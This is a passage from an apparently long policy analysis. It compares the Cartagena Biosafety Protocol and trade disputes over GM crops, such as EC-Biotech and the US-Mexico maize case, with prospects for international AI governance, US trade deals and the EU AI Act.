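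If the insect-resistant maize seed in the earlier example came from Iowa instead of Brazil, the importing country could still demand the same file, take the same 270 days and refuse the seed on the same grounds. But the Protocol would not oblige the US government to notify anyone, or to make the company legally responsible for the accuracy of its file. An importer that suspected false data would have to rely on its own law and on any help the US government chose to give.

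The State Department accepted in 2003 that American companies would in practice have to meet importing countries' rules. The United States did not change its own rules on imports.

The effect on funding is less clear. The convention requires its rich members to give new funds to poor ones, and the United States never took on that duty. However, the $420 million that Helms mentioned was to go through the Global Environment Facility, which also pays for other environmental work and accepts donors from outside the convention. The regime's main loss was therefore the American obligation to pay, rather than the money.

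The loss of American expertise may have mattered more. Three American agencies, the Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, regulated the world's largest GM harvest. If the United States had joined, it would have had to post its decisions and summaries of its risk assessments, and help train other countries' regulators. As an outsider, it could choose what to share. A new regulator in a poor country might reasonably have discounted American advice anyway, because it came from the main exporter's government.

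### Did the treaty work without the United States?

For seed, the Protocol could mostly work without the United States, because the main danger it addresses, harm to local plants and animals, arises where someone releases the organism. Maize grown in Iowa doesn't threaten wild plants in Ghana until somebody ships it there, and Ghana can refuse the shipment whether or not the United States has joined the Protocol.

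Grain is harder to control because it can grow if planted, and customs officers cannot follow each sack to the mill. Mexico, for example, banned the planting of GM maize but kept importing it as food. According to the Third World Network, a campaign group, modified genes still turned up in local maize, most likely because farmers had planted imported grain. The group's account does not prove that this was the route.

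Border rules also need officials to apply them. A country without a laboratory depends on the exporter's paperwork, and the United States and its allies worked hard to keep that paperwork simple. In *Implementing the Biosafety Protocol*, Falkner and Gupta described the treaty as becoming a global source of rules for trade in GMOs, but thought the most urgent task was to agree how exporters should identify GMOs in bulk shipments. Without that information, importers could not carry out risk assessments or enforce labelling.

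It is also hard to tell how much of the importers' power came from the treaty. Europe restricted GMOs before the Protocol existed. Gupta and Falkner (2006), in *The Influence of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, found that concerns about trade and competitiveness were driving policy on GM crops in Mexico, China and South Africa. A government worried about losing European customers would have had reason to be strict whether or not the United States had joined.

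American absence may even have made the regime's later work easier. The treaty lost some reach without the United States, but its parties were somewhat more willing to write strict rules. Canada, speaking for the Miami Group, had stopped the 1999 talks, and the United States could have resisted the 2006 rules on identifying shipments if it had been a party.

### American policy on AI since 2025

The United States has treated international AI governance similarly, taking part in some of it while opposing anything that looks like a global regulator. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it and the United Kingdom declined to sign a joint statement that China and dozens of other countries supported. That August it did not block consensus when the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the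 Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. That month the United States endorsed the voluntary declaration of the New Delhi AI summit, although Kratsios again rejected global governance at the summit. In July the United States sent only working-level officials to the Global Dialogue.

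In one respect, the United States is more isolated on AI than it was on biosafety, when five allies could argue its case from inside the convention. Only Paraguay sided with it in the vote on the AI panel. The comparison has limits, because a government gives up almost nothing by voting for a panel that only assesses evidence. A treaty that restricted AI companies might give other countries with large AI industries a reason to side with the United States.

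The Senate would be an obstacle even for a friendlier president. The United States has signed the biodiversity convention and the Council of Europe's AI convention but has ratified neither, so neither binds it. AI changes so fast that the drafters of a treaty could hardly avoid leaving details to later conferences, which would invite Hutchison's objection again.

### Control at home

The United States opposes global governance, but its government still intervenes in how AI companies release their models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result works as a licensing system anyway. On 12 June the Commerce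 Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

On 29 September, AI companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explain in *What's In A Name?* Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

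The biodiversity case had a similar gap between treaties and domestic law. The Congressional Research Service found that American law already met the convention's requirements, so the Senate was refusing to commit internationally to what the country was largely doing. An American government could likewise supervise AI developers closely while refusing to promise other countries that it would.

The lack of a promise matters to those countries because a later president could drop the American tests without breaking any agreement. Foreign governments also cannot tell what the tests covered, because the administration would not disclose how its framework operates, as The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The June episode also reversed the Protocol's arrangement, since the exporting state decided whether a product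 could go abroad and importing states had no formal say.

### China's position

China joined the Cartagena Protocol in 2005 and has also presented itself as a supporter of international institutions on AI. It signed the Paris statement and favours a central role for the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization. China has also stressed developing countries' access to AI, and this emphasis is likely to appeal to governments that worry about depending on American firms.

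None of this shows that China would accept outside limits on its own developers. Brazil belongs to the Protocol and still grows GM crops widely, and founding a cooperation body commits China to less than the Protocol requires of Brazil.

The United States and China have also talked directly. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow and had no means of verification, but it came from the two states that would have to carry it out. Tanner and colleagues, writing after the summer 2026 meetings, see the two countries moving further apart.

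### What importers can require

The biosafety regime is some evidence that other countries can set rules for AI without the United States. American grain companies wanted customers abroad, so they followed foreign rules that their government had opposed. The EU's AI Act relies on the same incentive. It applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code, but it must still obey the Act if it offers such models in the EU.

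This works best for large markets. A company may redesign a product or disclose its test results to keep European customers, but it could withdraw from a small country that asked for the same. Small countries would do better by adopting common requirements, and this is one practical reason to want a treaty even if the United States stays out. Such a treaty could cover how companies sell AI systems, what they tell users and who pays for damage.

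An AI treaty without the United States would do much less about how companies develop frontier AI than about what they sell abroad. A company can train a model, use it internally, and lose control of it or have it stolen before offering it to anyone abroad. An importing country would have no shipment to inspect or application to refuse. Limits on training, security requirements for a developer's computers and inspections of its laboratories all need the cooperation of the state where the developer operates. A treaty without the United States and China would therefore not reach most frontier development.

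The importers' market power gives them some influence over development. The EU could refuse a model unless its developer documented how it had trained and secured the model. The threat would weaken if the developer earned enough elsewhere, or kept its strongest model for internal use. The US government can act before a model's release without a treaty, as it did in June 2026.

A binding global AI treaty that includes the United States therefore looks unlikely in the next few years. Importing countries' rules on access to their markets will probably spread without one. Restrictions on development are more likely to come from American domestic law, or from a narrow agreement with China that a president could make without a Senate vote, than from a global treaty. The biosafety record offers little evidence about whether an agreement with China would last, because the Protocol never depended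 on the United States restraining its own developers.

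## Trade disputes over precautionary rules

When an importing country sets conditions for access to its market, the exporter's government can challenge them under trade law. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina filed complaints at the WTO about the EU's treatment of GM crops. One panel heard the three cases (DS291, DS292 and DS293) together as EC–Biotech. The EU was then called the European Communities at the WTO. In their article *European Communities*, Howse and Horn consider the dispute a harder test of the WTO's dispute system than any earlier case.

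The complaint was partly about countries outside Europe. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States told the panel that Europe's example had contributed to restrictions on GM crops in developing countries. Zambia had turned away American maize months earlier.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU applied in one member state, whose authority assessed the crop and sent the file to the other member states. If any of these states objected, the European Commission consulted its scientists and put a draft decision to a committee of national officials, where it needed a weighted majority. A draft that failed there went to ministers. If the ministers did not decide, the Commission had to adopt the decision itself.

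The EU approved nine applications under this system, then none for almost five years from October 1998, according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, a post by a farm group that favours the technology. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. They had enough votes in the committee to do it, and the Commission rarely pushed for a decision. The EU never passed a law or announced a decision to stop approvals, and it denied to the panel that a moratorium existed.

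The complainants also listed 27 products whose applications had stalled, and they challenged nine national bans. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had each banned GM maize or oilseed rape that the EU had already approved. EU law let a member state do this temporarily if it had grounds to think a crop was dangerous.

### "Undue delay" and missing risk assessments

WTO panels are supposed to finish in about six months. The biotech panel took two and a half years from the appointment of its members, partly because it consulted scientific experts and partly because all four governments asked for more time. Its September 2006 report found that a moratorium had existed in practice, without a formal decision, from June 1999 to August 2003. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history from the US government's trade office (USTR), sets out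 the findings.

The panel applied the SPS Agreement, under which governments must complete their approval procedures "without undue delay". It interpreted undue delay as an unjustifiable loss of time, so the reason for a delay mattered more than its length. The EU argued that the science was still developing and that better legislation was coming. The panel accepted that a regulator could be cautious about a particular crop and ask for more data. But it did not accept general uncertainty, or laws the EU had yet to pass, as a reason to stop making decisions. It found undue delay in the general moratorium and in 24 of the 27 product applications.

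The complainants lost most of their other arguments about the moratorium. They had claimed that it lacked a scientific basis, but the panel treated it as a way of running the approval procedure rather than a safety measure in its own right, so the EU did not need a risk assessment to justify it.

The nine national bans were safety measures, and the panel ruled against all of them because none rested on a risk assessment that met the SPS Agreement's definition. The agreement lets governments take provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, which is the closest it comes to a precaution clause. The panel found that this provision did not apply because the EU's own scientists had already assessed the crops, which showed that there was enough evidence for an assessment. A careful assessment by one regulator can therefore make it harder for another to justify a ban by citing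 scientific uncertainty.

The ruling also showed how a country could comply with the Cartagena Protocol and still break WTO law, as Cosbey and Burgiel had predicted. The Protocol allows open-ended extensions for decisions on seed, and a WTO panel could find that such an extension causes undue delay.

### Why the Protocol did not protect Europe

The EU asked the panel to interpret WTO law in light of the Protocol. It relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard guide to interpretation, which requires interpreters to take account of other rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The EU's argument depended on who counted as "the parties".

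Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account other relevant international law that applies between "the parties". The WTO panel report *European Communities* (2006) interpreted "the parties" as all WTO members, not just the governments in the dispute. The Cartagena Protocol did not qualify, since none of the three complainants had joined it. It had also taken effect only on 11 September 2003, 13 days after the WTO set up the panel. The panel also set aside the Convention on Biological Diversity, because the United States had never ratified it. The panel saw no reason why a state would agree to let treaties it had rejected change the meaning of those it had accepted.

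That last point is reasonable, but the test is very strict. Taiwan belongs to the WTO and cannot join United Nations treaties, so a panel that applied the test literally would never have to consider a UN treaty. The panel said it could still consult another treaty for the ordinary meaning of a word, much as it might use a dictionary, but it looked at the provisions the EU had picked out and found no need to rely on them.

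The panel left open what would happen if every government in a dispute belonged to the other treaty and all wanted the panel to apply it. *WTO and MEAs* (2007), a comment on a trade law blog, suggests that the panel was glad to avoid the question. The panel also declined to say whether precaution was a general principle of international law. The EU insisted that it was, while the United States replied that a principle without an agreed wording could not bind anyone.

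Because the United States had not joined the Protocol, importing countries lost a legal defence in this case. Its absence had seemed to matter little to them, since they could still refuse American seed. If a trade panel adopted this reading, an AI treaty without the United States could not protect its members from an American complaint about the rules it required them to pass.

### What the panel did not decide

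Supporters of both sides have read more into the ruling than it contains. According to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim report, the panel said it had not examined whether GM products are safe, whether they are "like" conventional ones, or whether the EU may require approval before sale. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a campaigners' reading of the interim report, points out that the complainants challenged how the EU had applied its biosafety law, not the law itself. A country could therefore keep a demanding approval system, as long as the system produced decisions.

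### What changed in Europe, and who won

The EU resumed approvals two years before the 2006 ruling, so the ruling can't have caused the change. In 2003 the EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded, and in May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweet maize for import as food. The complaint may have sped up the change, but the moratorium had been tied to the new rules from the start.

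The EU promised to comply with the ruling. When its deadline passed in January 2008, the United States asked for permission to retaliate. The EU objected, and the two sides suspended the arbitration the next month while they kept talking. The United States has never resumed it, and USTR still lists the case as pending. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks on biotechnology.

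Since then, the EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import, but planting has barely spread. The imports are mostly for animal feed, and the EU's livestock farmers depend on foreign soybeans. Member states still seldom reach a majority for or against an approval, so the Commission usually decides. European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make its members agree on whether to grow genetically modified crops. Under Directive 2015/412, a government can ask a company to leave its territory out of an application to grow a crop. If the company refuses, the government can impose a ban on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, but the ban may not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risks. Within months, 17 countries had opted out completely, along with regions of Belgium and the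 United Kingdom.

The nine earlier bans failed because governments called them safety measures but could not supply the assessments. The opt-out lets a government object to GM farming without claiming that the crop is dangerous. No WTO member has brought a case against it, so nobody knows whether it would survive one. Exporters may not think a case is worth the trouble, since they earn far more from trading grain than from selling seed to reluctant European farmers.

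The complainants won the case, but Europe kept most of its policy. The ruling established that a WTO member can't keep products out indefinitely by leaving applications undecided, which was a gain for exporters. But the EU still requires approval and labels. If the United States wanted to make Europe accept GM farming, it failed, since most EU members don't let farmers grow GM crops.

### Mexico's maize

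Mexico has a stronger cultural claim to protect maize than any European country, because the crop was first domesticated there. In February 2023 its president banned GM maize in dough and tortillas by decree. The decree also ordered government agencies to phase out GM maize in all other food and in animal feed, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *United States Prevailed in USMCA Dispute Against Mexico on Genetically Modified Corn*.

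The United States sells more maize to Mexico than to any other country, $5.6 billion worth in 2024, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. It brought its dispute over Mexico's biotech corn measures under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a regional trade treaty with its own panels, rather than at the WTO. The panel reported on 20 December 2024, 16 months after the United States requested it, and upheld all seven American claims. It found that Mexico had not based its measures on either international standards or a suitable risk assessment, according to the *Excerpt from the Final Report* (2024) from CBAN, a Canadian network that campaigns against GM crops.

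Mexico's membership in the Protocol didn't protect its measures. The economy ministry said it disagreed with the panel and still considered the measures consistent with public health and the rights of indigenous peoples. According to Opportimes, a Mexican business site, the ministry promised to comply anyway because the dispute system was a key part of the trade treaty and had served Mexico well in an earlier case about cars. In February 2025 the government declared the contested measures void.

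A month later Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of GM maize. Its position is now close to Europe's, since it imports GM grain but does not grow GM maize. In both cases, exporters used trade law to recover a market for grain, but domestic opposition to growing the crops survived.

### GM crops in the new American trade deals

Since 2025 the United States has tried to settle such questions in advance. It has offered lower tariffs in exchange for "agreements on reciprocal trade", and by mid-2026 it had signed nine, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. All nine require food safety measures to be based on science and risk, according to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American group that opposes the deals and backed Mexico in the maize case. The institute warns that the United States used similar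 language to defeat Mexico in that case.

Bangladesh's deal, signed in February 2026, goes further by opening the market to GM products without requiring labels. Halder reported in the Daily Star article *US meat, dairy and biotech to enter on easier terms* that this alarmed the country's fisheries and livestock adviser. A government that accepts those terms gives up mandatory labelling, one of the EU's main tools, which lets shoppers refuse a product that the regulator has approved.

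Article 2.3 of the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, available in the World Trade Institute's treaty database, forbids Malaysia to enter into agreements with other countries that contain "non-scientific" standards or food safety measures incompatible with American or international ones. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy found similar wording in the deals with Bangladesh, Cambodia, Guatemala and Taiwan. Malaysia and Bangladesh both belong to the Protocol. If its members agreed on stricter rules for GM grain, the United States could argue that these two countries had promised not to join in. The clause's reach is uncertain because nobody has tested it.

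The deals may not last. By mid-2026 Malaysia had not ratified its agreement, and a minister had called it dead, though his ministry later withdrew the remark. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* notes that the deals bypass Congress and all allow quick termination. The United States also lost one means of enforcing them in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorise the president's tariffs (Walczyk, *Trade Agreement Updates*, 2026).

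### American pressure on Europe's digital rules

The EU's AI Act has become a trade issue. Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy European regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, and two months later the American mission in Brussels sent the Commission objections to its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Most of the pressure since then has been about other laws.

In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with him, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxed the digital services of American companies, and the EU refused to give way (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The next month, American lawmakers asked him to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 to investigate the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, which regulate large online platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press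 Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Section 301 lets the US government decide for itself that a foreign practice is unfair and then impose tariffs. Trump soon announced an investigation over EU fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

In *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) attributes the breakdown in EU-US relations more to Trump's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 than to any dispute over technology. He thinks their AI policies are still slowly converging.

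### Why Europe postponed part of the AI Act

In July 2026 the EU loosened the AI Act's timetable with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first group's deadline moved 16 months from August 2026, and the second group's moved 12 months from August 2027.

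The case for American influence rests mainly on timing. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, three months after a joint statement with the United States in which both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The US government had complained about European technology rules all year, and the Commission had good reason to avoid a new fight over tariffs.

There is more evidence for domestic causes. In September 2024, before Trump won his second election, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned in a report for the Commission that EU technology rules were holding back European companies. The bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so companies would have had to comply before they knew how. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause.

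The EU's choice of what to postpone also suggests domestic motives rather than a concession to the United States. The amendment postponed high-risk duties, which apply to many European manufacturers, banks and employers. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to American developers and had applied since August 2025. It also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

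In August 2026 the United States pressed the EU to ease its rules on large companies' responsibility for their suppliers, and it could point to an EU pledge that such rules would not hamper trade (CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026)). The 2025 joint statement contains no equivalent pledge on the AI Act. American pressure may have made the postponement easier to defend in Brussels, but the domestic reasons are enough to explain it.

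Europe's delay in deciding on GM crops kept out American seed and grain, which gave the United States good reason to sue. The United States has no such reason to complain when Europe postpones AI rules, because American companies can then sell their systems with fewer obligations.

### Source code and access for regulators

Trade deals could limit AI rules more directly through clauses on source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program. Under Article 3.4 of the Malaysian agreement, Malaysia may not make American companies hand over source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. Companies want such clauses because a government that sees their code might pass it to a local competitor.

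The article has several exceptions. A regulator may require a company to provide source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as the regulator guards against leaks. Malaysia may also require a company to change its code to comply with the law, and the article does not apply to government purchases.

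So if an American chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, a Malaysian regulator could open an investigation and demand the relevant code. It would have a weaker case for requiring every developer to submit details of its training methods before launch, a rule that would resemble the Protocol's consent procedure. The regulator might argue that reviewing one model is a "specific examination", but the exception covers only code and algorithms, while the ban also covers other proprietary knowledge. Much of what a safety assessor would want to know about a frontier model, including its training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), is not source code in the ordinary sense.

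These clauses appear in the USMCA and in the EU's trade agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom, so the demand for them is not purely American. A country bound by one could still test a model by giving it tasks and recording the answers, without asking for any secrets.

### From lawsuits to tariff threats

A WTO case over AI similar to EC–Biotech is unlikely. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panel rulings, has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can now prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The EU and some other members have agreed on a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

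The law would also be harder for a complainant to use. The SPS Agreement covers food, plants and animals, and the European bans failed because they did not meet its requirement for a risk assessment. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service. A country's obligations under WTO rules on services depend heavily on which sectors it has agreed to open to foreign companies, and those rules contain no general duty to base regulation on a risk assessment. WTO rules on technical standards for goods could still apply to a car or a medical device with AI built in.

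Tariff threats are faster and don't need a panel's approval. EC–Biotech took three and a half years from complaint to adopted ruling, and the United States never retaliated. In November 2026, the United States found under Section 301 that the manufacturing policies of 14 economies, including the EU, were unreasonable (USTR 2026), and it proposed new tariffs on all of them. Those findings concern excess factory capacity, not AI, but the same law would allow a case against AI rules. The Malaysian agreement also leaves this option open, since Article 7.4 preserves each side's right to impose further tariffs over practices it considers unfair.

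The EU is a large enough market to resist American tariff threats, as it did over digital taxes. The United States also cannot easily call foreign pre-release tests of AI models a trade barrier when it runs similar tests on its own companies' models. This inconsistency would weaken its case before a trade dispute panel, but a president can threaten tariffs without bringing a case.

Smaller countries are less able to resist trade pressure. Bangladesh needs the American market for its clothing exports far more than American companies need Bangladesh. Most such countries have not yet written detailed AI laws, so they may accept limits on future rules in exchange for lower tariffs now. Trade pressure will probably affect AI regulation most in these countries, but the effect would be hard to detect because there is no trade dispute over a rule that a government never proposes.

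## Capacity-building in developing countries

Most developing countries that joined the Protocol had no biosafety law and few scientists who could assess a GM crop. Article 22 of the treaty requires parties to cooperate in building "human resources and institutional capacities in biosafety", especially in the least developed countries and small island states. The article sets no budget or deadline. The largest source of money was the Global Environment Facility (GEF), through which richer governments fund environmental projects in poorer countries. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) managed most of the GEF's biosafety spending.

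### A framework for every country

UNEP began the main project in June 2001, two years before the Protocol took effect. Each participating government would draft a national biosafety framework, consisting of a policy, a draft law, a procedure for handling applications, a method of risk assessment and a way to consult the public. The plan gave officials 18 months, with six to survey the country's laws and research, six to consult and train people, and six to write the draft framework.

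The table groups the allocations reported in the GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety* (2006). Many countries took part in more than one activity.

| Purpose | Countries | GEF money |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilot projects | 17 | $2.7 million |
| Drafting frameworks | 130 | $33.9 million |
| Putting frameworks into practice | 12 | $9.2 million |
| Joining the Biosafety Clearing-House | 139 | $13.5 million |

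The average country received about $145,000 to draft its framework and added about $75,000 of its own. Supervision was thin. One UNEP coordinator was responsible for 39 countries, and by August 2005 UNEP staff had made only one visit to 62 of the 120 countries then in the project and none to another 23. The regional workshops lasted three or four days, and most admitted no more than four people per country, some of whom later changed jobs or emigrated. Countries drafting a framework usually got an introductory course in risk assessment, while most of those putting one into practice got a week of intensive training.

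The evaluators asked people in 17 countries to rate UNEP's advice. Ten countries gave its advice on science, risk assessment and enforcement a low rating, and only one gave it a high rating. Its legal advice received seven low ratings and five high ones. Countries that already had experience with GMOs benefited most from the programme, and those starting from nothing benefited least.

### From a draft to a working regulator

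The programme succeeded if measured by the number of documents it produced. *Terminal Evaluation Review form* (Watts, 2017), a review for the GEF's evaluation office, reports 123 completed frameworks. UNEP's own evaluators graded a sample of 37 and found 23 at least moderately satisfactory. Spending more in a country did not produce a better framework.

Far fewer countries went on to build a working system. By 2016, about 25–30% (roughly 31 to 37 of the 123) had moved steadily into implementation, and another 25–30% had taken no significant steps. The rest typically had a law or a designated authority but lacked the regulations and procedures to operate the system.

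These figures do not cover laboratories. Even the more advanced countries told the evaluators that they needed money for laboratory equipment and staff, and only 11 of the 37 countries sampled had a regular budget for their biosafety system. Fifteen years after the programme began, the share of countries with a working law, a regulator and an adequate laboratory was therefore probably below 25–30%.

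The GEF later helped fund the next step, approving 37 more projects to put frameworks into practice, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Financial Mechanism and Resource Mobilization*. The UN Environment Evaluation Office's *Terminal evaluation of selected UNEP GEF biosafety implementation projects* (2012) covers 15 such national projects, which each ran for about four or five years.

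In 2006, the GEF's evaluators warned of "paper compliance", meaning laws that exist but that nobody applies. All the new draft laws they examined called for a full scientific advisory committee, but in 62% of the countries where they checked, shortages of scientists and equipment made such committees very difficult to staff. A company applying to sell seed in those countries could wait indefinitely for a committee to be formed. In some countries the problem had not arisen because no company had applied, including two countries that had completed comprehensive frameworks.

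### Rival sponsors

About 16 other agencies also paid for biosafety projects. Together with the GEF and the recipient governments, they had committed about $157 million since 1999, and GEF projects made up about 55% of the total. The evaluators found little coordination among donors. In Africa, the sponsors also disagreed about what a good biosafety law should do.

The African Model Law on Safety in Biotechnology was the cautious option. Experts drafted it in 2001 for the Organisation of African Unity, which became the African Union the next year. Its leading advocate was Tewolde Egziabher, the Ethiopian scientist who had spoken for the Like-Minded Group in the Protocol talks. The draft covered processed products as well as living GMOs, and it made whoever introduced a GMO liable for harm even if they had not been negligent. African negotiators had failed to get either rule into the Protocol.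 The African Union recommended the model to its members in 2003, and German aid later supported the Union's biosafety work.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) promoted a different approach through its Program for Biosafety Systems, which began in 2003. The International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington ran the programme. Its staff helped governments write laws, train reviewers and supervise field trials, and they favoured rules that let regulators reach decisions at reasonable cost. Campaigners accused USAID of opening markets for American seed companies.

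The African Union's development agency later set up the African Biosafety Network of Expertise with money from the Gates Foundation. Regulators could get training from African specialists instead of European or American ones. The foundation was not a neutral sponsor, since it also funded research on GM crops.

Nigeria worked with both the USAID programme and the African network. It passed a biosafety law in 2015 and cleared an insect-resistant cowpea for farmers in 2019. This fits the idea that training helps regulators reach decisions. But the sponsors tended to work where researchers already had a crop in field trials, so they may have picked governments that were likely to approve one anyway.

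### Did donors export European caution?

Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist, argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that Europe's influence kept GM crops out of Africa. In his account, European governments supplied aid and advice and supported the UN's programmes, while European campaign groups lobbied African officials. African exporters worried about losing European customers, and many in Africa's urban elites had close cultural ties to Europe and shared its distaste for GM food.

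Paarlberg thought rich countries could refuse GM crops without much harm because their farmers were already productive and their people well fed. Delay harmed African farmers more because they had low yields and lost much of their harvest to drought and insects. When he wrote, South Africa was the only African country that grew GM crops commercially.

Paarlberg thinks the UNEP programme helped steer governments toward European-style regulation, but the GEF Evaluation Office concluded that UNEP and the other agencies had stayed neutral between supporters and opponents of GMOs. That finding only partly addresses his objection, because the evaluators checked whether the support was consistent with the Protocol, while Paarlberg objects to the kind of regulation the Protocol calls for. A programme could follow the Protocol fully and still leave a poor country with an approval system it could not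 run.

The programme seems unlikely to have changed many minds, since a four-day workshop for four officials would do little to convert a government to European views. If the programme did make countries stricter, it was probably through the draft laws, which required committees and procedures before anyone could approve a crop.

Paarlberg's critics reply that African governments had reasons of their own. In the Protocol talks, African negotiators wanted stricter rules on grain than the EU did. Many African farmers save seed from one harvest to plant the next, so they had reason to worry about depending on companies that patent seed. They also had less to gain than American farmers from the crops on sale. Tsioumani notes that developers had concentrated on a few crops suited to the farms and markets of rich countries.

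Paarlberg's case for European influence is best supported on trade, because Europe's rules did threaten African exports. But a government that protects its exporters is pursuing its own interest, even when a foreign law creates the risk, so European influence and African reasons are hard to separate. Burkina Faso fits neither explanation neatly. Despite close ties to France, it began growing GM cotton commercially in 2008, then abandoned it within a decade because the fibres were too short.

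### Zambia in 2002

When American maize reached Zambia during the 2002 food shortage, the country had no biosafety law and no regulator that could assess GM food. American officials pointed out that their own citizens ate the same maize. Zambian critics answered that Americans ate far less of it than the many Zambians who had maize at nearly every meal. Their concern about exposure was reasonable, and a country with its own food safety scientists could have investigated it.

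Instead, the government sent a team of scientists and economists to South Africa, Europe and the United States to gather outside opinions. The team advised against accepting the maize, and in October the government confirmed its refusal. Tsioumani reports that the government gave environmental as well as economic reasons.

The lack of assessors made it hard for Zambian ministers to defend accepting GM maize, but it doesn't fully explain why they refused it. Lesotho and Swaziland had no working regulators either, and they accepted whole grain. Milling would have prevented planting, and the United States refused to mill the maize before export. Zambia, however, would not take GM maize even as flour. Laboratory tests also could not have shown the government how European buyers would react.

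The World Food Programme then had to remove GM maize already in the country and find conventional grain, much of it from elsewhere in Africa. European donors could help more easily than the United States, because they often gave cash for food purchases in the region while the United States mostly gave American grain. Replacement supplies took time to arrive, and hungry villagers looted some of the rejected maize.

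The mass starvation some had predicted did not happen, and in 2003 better weather roughly doubled the maize harvest. How much extra hunger the refusal caused is still in dispute. The harm to Zambia was bearable partly because other grain was available and donors would pay for it, which a government in a worse year could not count on.

### The action plan and the Yerevan conference

The parties adopted a new capacity-building action plan in 2022. The plan lists activities and indicators for 14 goals that it shares with a wider plan for implementing the Protocol (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, *Decisions of the Tenth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties*, 2023). The parties agreed to evaluate both plans midway, alongside their fifth review of the Protocol's effectiveness (Convention on Biological Diversity).

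The Protocol's own budget cannot pay for much capacity-building. It came to $2.77 million in 2022, most of it for staff and running costs. China was the largest contributor, assessed at $404,359, while Lesotho and Burundi each owed $34. If the United States had been a party and paid the maximum share of 22%, it would have owed about $519,000. Training and equipment depend mainly on the GEF and individual donors.

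That money is getting scarcer. At the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, delegates pointed to a 27% drop in environmental funding for 2026–30, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Developed countries had also missed their target of giving developing countries at least $20 billion a year for biodiversity by 2025. Some of them wanted emerging economies to contribute too. Under the compromise, countries willing to join the list of donors can "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference in 2028.

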